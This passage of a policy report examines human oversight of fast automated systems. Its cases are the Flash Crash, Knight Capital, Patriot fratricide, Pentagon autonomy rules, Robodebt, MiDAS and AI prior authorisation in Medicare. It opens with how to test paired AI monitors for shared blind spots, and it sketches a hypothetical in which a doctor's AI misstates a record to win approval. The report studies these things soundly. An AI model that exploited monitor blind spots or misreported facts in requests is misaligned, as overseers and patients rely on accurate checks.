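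The agency's staff would also have to test the monitors together on known faults, such as past decisions that were overturned on appeal. An AI model could write test cases more cheaply, but it might leave out the kinds of faults AI models tend to miss. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, a test of 100 faults should include about one that both miss. Only about one in 300 such tests would include five or more, so that result would be strong evidence of a shared blind spot. Detecting a smaller overlap, such as a joint miss rate of 3% instead of 1%, would require testing several hundred faults.

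Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known answers, so the agency should repeat the test whenever it replaces a monitor or an agent. Some of the tests should remove a document as it passes from one agent to another, because a monitor that detects a bad decision may still fail to detect missing evidence.

People also have to read some cases themselves to find faults that nobody thought to test for. They should include cases on which the monitors agree, and they should read whole claims instead of single messages. Suppose five bad messages a day get past both monitors. Someone reading messages at random would find about one bad message in every 200,000. But if each bad message causes an error in a different claim, one claim in 800 is wrong, and the agency's 20 reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within 12 working days.

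The reviewers would have to work from the original documents, because an AI summary of Ana's file might leave out the same line of the payslip that both monitors missed. Any fault the reviewers find can then go into the next test of the monitors.

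## Can people intervene when machines act faster than they do?

The benefits agency's reviewers could need 12 working days to find an error that both monitors had missed, but some machines do damage in seconds. Stock exchanges and air-defence crews used such machines long before AI agents existed, and their accidents show when a person can still intervene.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to one investor's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The investor could have managed the sale personally but used a program that sold at 9% of the previous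 minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon automated traders were buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. The regulators' final report, collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, found that high-speed traders traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their own holdings. This reselling counted as volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If automated traders then resold contracts to one another until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new buyer had arrived.

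By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had shrunk to a quarter of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, software at the CME, the exchange that lists the contracts, automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers then began to return, and prices recovered.

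A person would have been too slow to order that pause, because the E-Mini had lost 1.7% in the previous 15 seconds. The seller's program kept running after the pause, until 2:51, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 contracts in its last six minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace. Prices rose despite this selling, so the size of the order alone can't explain the crash. The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to come back.

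It did less for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that switched off after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the risk. This was prudent for each firm, but when many did it at once, some shares had almost no buyers and a few sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their earlier level, but someone who had sold at a 55% loss got nothing back.

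CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for more such "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee agreed the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it could be too short after major news. People need more than five seconds to check whether news is true, although programs can recalculate in that time.

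### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong:

1. The software split customers' orders into smaller ones. An old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete.
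2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the old function.
3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
4. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. On the eighth server, the switch still did so, and the function no longer had a working counter to stop it.

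Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Staff had received warnings well before this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the order software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old function. Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and people generally didn't read them.

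Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarm, so it relied entirely on people to spot trouble. It also didn't display the limits that applied, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so no supervisor could have enforced that limit by hand.

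A supervisor could still have prevented most of the loss. If losses built up evenly, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting the software after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on the old function there as well.

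Knight had missed an earlier chance to fix its controls. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. It charged the company rather than the technician, who would have been easy to blame. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under its market access rule.

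### How limits and circuit breakers work

That rule requires brokers to have controls that block bad orders before they reach the market. In its simplest form, such a pre-trade limit lets an order through only if

current position + orders still waiting + new order ≤ limit

Suppose a broker has a limit of $2 million, holds $1.5 million of shares and has $400,000 of buy orders waiting. The software would reject a new order for $200,000, because it would bring the total to $2.1 million. If the software did not count waiting orders, a fast program could send hundreds of orders before the first one counted towards its position. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that did not include waiting orders.

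The rule also covers duplicate orders and orders of an unreasonable size or price. For Knight, the most useful check would have been to compare the number of shares customers had asked for with the number the software was ordering. People set these limits in advance and decide what happens after a block, while software checks and blocks orders in less than a second. This is a form of supervision by exception, but the system stops before it refers the problem to a person.

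A circuit breaker stops a whole market, or trading in one share, after a large price move. Under rules that American exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pauses give people time to read the news, call one another and decide what a share is worth.

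Circuit breakers can also cause the selling rush they are meant to prevent. China introduced one in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall, so traders who saw prices approaching a threshold had good reason to sell while they still could.

These controls suit a stock market because orders pass through brokers and exchanges that can stop them, and a short pause usually does little harm. The damage is mostly financial, so someone can repay it, and exchanges can cancel the most extreme trades. They can't cancel every mistaken trade, because the buyer may already have sold the shares to someone else who did nothing wrong.

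AI agents from different companies that deal with one another over the internet often have nothing like an exchange. The invented benefits agency is better placed, because every suspension goes through its payment agent. The agency suspends about 200 claims a day, or 25 an hour, so software could stop further suspensions once there were 50 in an hour. If a fault made the agent try to suspend all 4,000 of the day's claims, the software would stop it after 50. But this limit wouldn't have helped Ana or the 59 others with holiday pay, because their suspensions were part of a normal day's total.

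### Air defence and the Patriot deaths

Pausing is much harder to defend when a missile is approaching. A missile that travels one kilometre a second and comes into view 30 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If the defenders have to fire at least ten seconds before impact, they have 20 seconds to decide, or five seconds per missile if four arrive together. A gun that can't fire without a person's approval might protect nobody, which is why even many critics of autonomous weapons accept some automatic defences.

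The risk is that an air-defence system may fire at something other than a missile. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it returned to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the Tornado's loss and found that the Patriot system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft in the area. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

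The crew had far more than the C-RAM operator's half second, but they had little information that the machine lacked. They were in much the same position as a benefits reviewer whose screen shows only "82, suspend". More time would have helped them mainly by bringing new evidence.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operations had been largely automatic. It noted that the batteries dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Even that small error rate would be dangerous with so many friendly aircraft flying, but the same system would be much safer where there were none. Commanders have hours to decide in advance when and where to allow automatic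 fire, so they can take this difference into account.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that says "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no fixed level suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for leaving the phrase ambiguous.

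A flexible rule has some merit, because a gun that shoots at rockets needs a different amount of human judgment than a drone that hunts for people. But an outsider would struggle to show that anyone had broken such a rule. A commander may also exercise that judgment well before the attack, when choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target.

The Department of Defense's directive requires most new autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The weapons must pass realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, and must have clear steps for switching its functions on and off. The rules don't ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and they don't cover cyberweapons.

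One exemption from senior approval reflects the argument about speed. It covers operator-supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems may select only "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. That limit depends on correct identification, and the Patriot crew wrongly thought they were shooting at an object with nobody inside.

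In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not require a person to approve each attack beforehand, if that is what the official meant. Just Security roughly equates a human in the loop with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and a human on the loop with its category of operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon also has a third category, autonomous weapons.

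The 2023 text is a reliable guide to these rules only up to the summer of 2026, because they may have changed since. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June and puts the deadline at 3 September.

CSIS also wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that finds, tracks and attacks a target as a weapon. This would matter for AI that only recommends targets, because a missile can meet every requirement for human control even if the person who launches it relies on a list that an AI system compiled.

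Congress may set its own rules. A defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would turn the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but NOTUS notes that the text doesn't define that judgment. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

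The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together, and plans to have it partly working by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. This requires large numbers of drones, and assigning an operator to each one would lose part of the saving. An army may therefore stop having people supervise each drone, even where they could react in time.

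### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who decides what the military may do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he did not object to the weapons in principle. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

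Each side had a point. A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and the directive itself requires reliable weapons. But nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander can't plan around software that a company might withdraw in the middle of a war. In its June memorandum, the White House adopted the second argument and directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

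The dispute over fully autonomous weapons left out a more immediate use of AI, which is helping people choose targets. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. One officer working around the clock to approve them all would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Thirty officers could have spent 43 minutes on each.

Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't clear whether AI contributed to the mistake. But an officer approving targets quickly would be unlikely to catch this kind of error, because they would have to look beyond the target list for evidence that the building's use had changed. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September told lawmakers more generally that human approval might not be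 enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The case for automatic defence depends on a missile arriving in seconds. That is no reason to hurry an attack on a school, which will still be there tomorrow. Some planned strikes are urgent, for example when a commander is about to leave a house, but military planners should have to show that urgency for each kind of target instead of relying on the case for air defence.

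### Dickerson's objection

In Military Times in March 2026, Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, a government technology team, criticized the military's reliance on a human in the loop. He wrote that someone whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Like Bainbridge, he expects such a person's attention and skills to fade.

His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. An operator had to confirm its actions, which was supposed to guarantee safety. But the machine often stopped with an error message that explained little, and operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. They also pressed P when the software really failed. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three died.

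The Therac-25's operators had time to stop a treatment and call an engineer, and most patients could have waited a day. The case is therefore strong evidence that meaningless prompts destroy attention, but not that people are useless whenever a machine is fast. It also supports physically blocking dangerous settings, a remedy that resembles a pre-trade limit. An earlier model had hardware that did this, but the manufacturer left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

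Dickerson argues that in war the illusion of human oversight is worse than having none, because it creates confidence without control. This is true if commanders would use the system less, or test it more, without a human operator. If they would use it the same way, an operator who stops even one bad attack in 50 is better than nobody. The Pentagon could measure how many bad attacks operators stop by planting errors in exercises.

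### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments have publicly promised to keep a person in charge. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. NOTUS reported that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the American military to let AI make that decision.

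The argument for speed also applies to nuclear launch decisions. Missiles can travel between continents in about half an hour, and a president who waits may lose some of the weapons needed to respond. States still leave the decision to a human because nobody can undo or compensate for a mistaken launch. They have also made waiting less dangerous. Submarines that are hard to find can survive a first strike, so a country that has them doesn't need to fire in response to a warning that might be false.

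In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. The system lacked this knowledge about the world.

A promise about the final decision doesn't cover the advice that leads up to it. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was taking over from human judgment in military affairs, "including in the nuclear domain", according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). A president who had ten minutes to decide from an AI-written summary would satisfy the commitments but might have no real basis for disagreeing with the summary. Keeping an officer like Petrov, several steps below the president, may be just as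 important as keeping the final decision with the president.

### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of a mistake

A machine's speed is a poor guide to whether people can intervene. It matters more how long an error takes to do irreparable damage, and what is lost while a person checks. The agents suspended Ana's claim in less than a minute, but she would lose nothing until her next payment was due, so someone could have reversed the suspension days later without harming her.

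| Action | If the machine is wrong | If a person takes time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sending share orders | Losses in money, and exchanges may cancel some trades | A short pause usually costs little |
| Approving a benefit | The agency overpays and the claimant may end up in debt | An eligible claimant goes without income |
| Suspending a benefit | The claimant may miss the rent and lose her home | The agency may pay for a few extra days |
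| Shooting at an incoming missile | The crew of a misidentified aircraft may die | The missile may hit |
| Bombing a fixed building | People die | Often little is lost |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Nobody can undo it | The country may lose some of its weapons |

Delaying an action so that a person can check it is worthwhile if

p × q × H > D

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, q the chance that the person notices in the time available, H the harm prevented by stopping a wrong action, and D the loss caused by the delay. As an invented example, suppose an agency holds each proposed suspension of a $1,100 monthly benefit for two days. The delay costs the agency about $73 if the claimant is ineligible. A wrongful suspension costs the claimant a month's income, and a reviewer who can see the payslip catches 90% of wrongful suspensions. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the check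 is worthwhile if more than about 7% of proposed suspensions are wrong. The threshold is lower once we account for the fact that losing $1,100 surely harms a claimant more than it harms the agency.

The formula also shows why the C-RAM operator's veto is worth so little. H is enormous, but the operator has half a second to decide, so q is close to zero and a larger H would not make the veto more useful. Designers can raise q by giving people better evidence or letting them decide earlier, as when a commander decides where automatic fire is allowed. They can also reduce D, as navies did with nuclear submarines, or reduce H by making actions easier to undo.

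Small reversible actions can add up to irreversible harm. Any one of Knight's four million trades would have been trivial by itself. A benefits agency can easily reverse one suspension, but 4,000 suspensions on the day before rent is due would overwhelm its appeals staff, and some claimants would lose their homes before anyone reviewed their cases. The agency therefore needs a limit on the total number of suspensions as well as a way to reverse each one.

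## What happened when public agencies removed or kept human review

Benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have made tens of thousands of wrongful decisions. Australia and Michigan had removed most of the human work from finding overpayments and fraud, while Dutch officials still reviewed the files. The cases also differ in what staff could find out and in what the agency did when a claimant failed to reply.

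### Robodebt: checks the software replaced

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010, began in 2015. The government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone in November 2019. The software compared two sets of records and did some arithmetic, so it wasn't really AI, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* pointed out.

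Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, while employers report annual pay to the tax office. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer used to contact the recipient, read the file and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from the employer. Robodebt instead sent the recipient a notice asking her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit she had received. This account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), as reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

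Averaging works when wages are steady but can produce false debts when they vary. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$500 in each of those fortnights. If the rules let her earn A$150 and then cut her benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar, the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty. People on income support are more likely than most to have income that varies like this.

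Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. A staff whistleblower said in 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already sent in. A pilot had shown that about 60% of the planned interventions would probably produce inaccurate debts.

The number of cases partly explains the temptation to remove human review. Officers had been reviewing about 20,000 mismatched files a year. The scheme's first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three years, or about 14 times as many a year. But the commission thought the files officers had already reviewed probably contained most of the real overpayments. The software was therefore working through cases less likely to involve a debt, with weaker evidence for each one.

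Human review alone would not have been enough, although the lawyer quoted by IDM summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". An officer who could see only the averaged figure would have approved the student's debt, and the averaging broke social security law however many people signed off on it. Australia had dropped the phone call to the employer, and a reviewer with a two-minute limit would not have made that call either.

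Staff noticed the errors, which is some support for keeping people close to the cases. But this didn't help much, because managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and left the staff's concerns out of their briefings to the minister. Two departments also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was supposed to provide an outside check.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission also knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

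### What Michigan's numbers can prove

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MiDAS without human review from October 2013 to August 2015, Government Technology reported. The system sent people questionnaires, often to online accounts they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The state could demand the money back plus a 400% penalty, so someone accused of taking $1,000 owed $5,000.

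A woman whom Northern Express (2025) calls Martin worked part-time while claiming benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures didn't match. Without any human review, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name. In Australia, the government itself averaged people's pay, and it charged them with debts rather than fraud.

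The state later reviewed its fraud findings and separated those that software had made alone from those with some human involvement.

| | Software alone | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |

The first column comes from a submission to the Maryland General Assembly. The better-known 93% figure is from an earlier stage, when the agency had reviewed 22,427 automated findings, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. Comparing 93% with 44% therefore slightly exaggerates the gap.

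The data can't show that human involvement halved the error rate, or that it would have spared about 16,000 of the people whom the software accused alone, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. Staff may have become involved mainly when a claimant answered the questionnaire, which would have left the software with the cases that had the least evidence. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from an interview to a few keystrokes. And the percentages cover only people the agency accused, so they leave out any honest claimants whom staff cleared before a finding of fraud, and any frauds that staff missed.

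Of the 22,589 fraud findings that involved a person, nearly half, or roughly 10,000, were wrong. An agency could truthfully have said that it had a human in the loop for all of them, but involving a person the way Michigan did was not an adequate safeguard, regardless of how the cases were assigned.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) said that only trained staff had made fraud findings since August 2015. Human review brought back delays. During the pandemic, the agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations, partly because of rules in MiDAS. In December 2022, auditors found that it had made no payments on nearly 80% of about 800,000 open cases, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, since criminals targeted unemployment benefits heavily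 in those years, but the honest claimants among them also went unpaid, even though they had not been found to have committed fraud.

A group of people accused under the old system also waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). This delay is a problem for anyone who would rely on appeals and lawsuits instead of review before the decision.

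### Reviewers who stayed and changed little

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score the risk of childcare benefit applications, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score, and that the officials received no information about why a score was high. They knew only that it was high, which gave them a reason to look for something wrong.

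Officials often found a problem because the rules were so strict. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the entire benefit. For example, a hypothetical family that received €10,000 and couldn't document a €200 contribution would owe the full €10,000. Checking the file more carefully would not change the result.

Software did not cause all the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which hurt tens of thousands of families and led the cabinet to resign in January 2021. Officials investigating childcare agencies stopped payments to whole groups of parents because some were under suspicion. The scandal is therefore weak evidence that people protect claimants from software. The officials needed the reasons for each score, and a law that let them ask parents to repay €200 instead of €10,000.

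Some American insurance doctors seem to have had even less of a role. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already picked out claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and a doctor could sign a batch of refusals without opening the patients' files. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

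Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said nobody went without care, because these decisions came after treatment. That last point matters, but a patient can still end up with the bill. Some of the refusals were probably correct, since software can match codes well. But in that case the doctor contributed a signature and no medical judgment, even though many states require a doctor to make such decisions. Crootof and colleagues would call this a stand-in role.

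### Cancelling loans without an application

The United States cancels federal student loans for people with a total and permanent disability. For years, borrowers had to apply, even when other government records already showed they qualified. State attorneys general complained in 2019 that the government had identified more than 42,000 eligible veterans, but fewer than 9,000 had applied.

The Education Department then began cancelling veterans' loans without an application. In August 2021 it extended this to people it could identify from Social Security's disability records. The first group identified this way had more than 323,000 borrowers, who owed $5.8 billion, or about $18,000 each. Anyone who preferred to keep the loan could opt out.

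The same programme had previously required borrowers to send in proof of their income for three years after a loan was cancelled, and the department could reinstate the loan if they didn't. Congress's audit office found in 2016 that 98% of reinstatements happened because of missing paperwork, and hardly any because the borrower earned too much. The agencies in Michigan and Australia made the same mistake when they treated a missing reply as if it established a fact about the claimant.

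Automatic cancellation worked partly because someone at Social Security had already made the difficult judgment, based on medical evidence, that the person was disabled. The software only had to match two records. It also helped that the software could only grant cancellations, and people it failed to match could still apply in the old way. However, the take-up figures don't show how many loans the department cancelled by mistake. The same result would be harder to get with a benefit that depends on this month's wages, because there is no earlier decision to rely on.

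### AI may approve, but only a clinician may deny

Rules in health coverage now formalise this asymmetry, which this report calls one-sided automation. They let software approve a request by itself but require a person to make any refusal.

California adopted a version in SB 1120, in force since January 2025. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must make that decision, and the software must use the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups.

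The largest public trial is in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began requiring it for 13 services in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. The AI can speed up likely approvals, according to the software vendor Kaizen Automation, but only a clinician can refuse a request.

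The first results are poor. The digital-rights group EFF sued for records and obtained about 1,000 pages. CMS wanted answers within 72 hours, but the companies missed that deadline for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. At the University of Washington's hospitals, the approval time for urgent requests rose from one day to 15 to 20 days, according to figures published by Senator Cantwell's office.

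Critics of the pilot chose which of these facts to publicise, and a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS picked the 13 services because it thought Medicare was paying for too many of them. CMS had released no comprehensive data on WISeR by June, according to a letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). Without such data, outsiders can't tell how long the clinicians spend on each refusal or how often they overrule the AI, so they can't yet judge whether the clinicians' review works.

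One way insurers can get around a requirement that clinicians sign refusals is to delay their answer. A patient in pain who hears nothing for six weeks has in effect been refused care, without a clinician having to sign the refusal. California's law forbids delays caused by software, but an insurer could still blame a slow answer on its staff.

The delays don't seem to come from clinicians reviewing requests carefully, either. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, one of the companies, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. This was the right fallback for an unfinished system, since nobody lost care because of untested software. Yet doctors in Ohio, Innovaccer's state, complained in March of long waits, and one had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Automatic approval doesn't help patients whose requests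 are held up before or after that step.

Financial incentives can also undermine the protection. CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves, so they earn money from refusals unless an appeal reverses them. DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS believes this arrangement rewards companies for getting the decision right the first time. But EFF found that a low quality score reduces a company's payment rate by only 5 to 10%.

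In a hypothetical example, a company earns $500 for each refusal that stands, so 1,000 justified refusals earn it $500,000. If it adds 200 unjustified refusals, loses 20 of them on appeal and takes the full 10% payment cut, it earns $531,000. CMS can also remove the company from the pilot, which is a much bigger threat if the company believes CMS would do it. Even an honest clinician on the company's payroll may work with a screen, targets and hours that her employer designed to favor refusals.

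WISeR may be repealed before anyone can answer these questions. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes this possibility, which follows a finding by the congressional audit office.

### When the doctor's AI writes to the insurer's AI

Prior authorisation is also turning into an AI-to-AI interaction. Doctors use chatbots to write requests and appeals, and one rehabilitation doctor told the New York Times in 2024 that this had halved the time he spent on them and made approval much more likely. Georgetown CHIR reports that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, already use AI to process requests, and that patient groups say some refusals have come from AI alone.

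The evidence describes the doctors' and insurers' sides much better than the exchanges between them. EFF says little is known even about the AI that WISeR's companies use, although they are doing public work. One doctor's success could come from clearer letters, or from letters that make patients seem to meet the insurer's criteria better than they do.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer pays for a back operation only if six weeks of physiotherapy have failed. The doctor's AI drafts a request saying they have, although the patient's notes record only that she started physiotherapy. The insurer's AI finds the required statement and approves the operation in seconds. Under a one-sided rule, no clinician at the insurer reviews the approval. The doctor should have caught the error when signing the request, but signing AI drafts is the kind of work in which people stop checking. The patient then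 has surgery she may not have needed.

One-sided automation therefore protects people best where a wrong approval costs only money, as with a cancelled loan. For surgery or strong drugs, the insurer should also have clinicians check a random sample of approvals against the original notes. Requiring the doctor's AI to attach the physiotherapy record would also help, because the insurer's software could then check the record and not just the claim about it.

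AI could still help patients who now give up without appealing. DelBene's letter cites a 2018 inspector general's report on Medicare Advantage in which 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. People appealed only about 1% of refusals, so out of 10,000, about 100 were appealed and 75 overturned. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,900 were wrong. If AI-written letters raised the appeal rate to 20%, the insurer would have 2,000 appeals to handle. The success rate would probably fall, since people with the strongest cases may be the ones who appeal now, but many more patients would get care they were entitled to. The insurer would also have a strong reason to let its own AI answer the letters.

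### The UAE's plan for half its government

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious government programme. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. The agents would provide "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Sheikh Mohammed said AI could already run a series of actions without human intervention.

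Other officials put more emphasis on people. In January the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, had said that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The Week's *Human-centric AI* describes agents carrying out and coordinating the work while officials set priorities and judge consequential matters.

A UAE decree-law reported in December lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions without amending each separate law, according to Al Amir in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. AI may not exercise discretionary powers, though it may analyse such cases and make recommendations. Human oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system works. If a decision has legal consequences, the people affected must be told about any substantive part AI played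 in preparing it, and they keep their existing rights to object and ask for a review.

Much will depend on which decisions count as discretionary. Deciding that Martin had committed fraud meant judging her intentions, so a person would presumably have to make that decision. Robodebt is harder to classify because dividing annual pay by 26 looks like pure arithmetic, and officials could have treated it as a task with no discretion. But they had already used discretion when they chose to accept an average as proof of what someone had earned.

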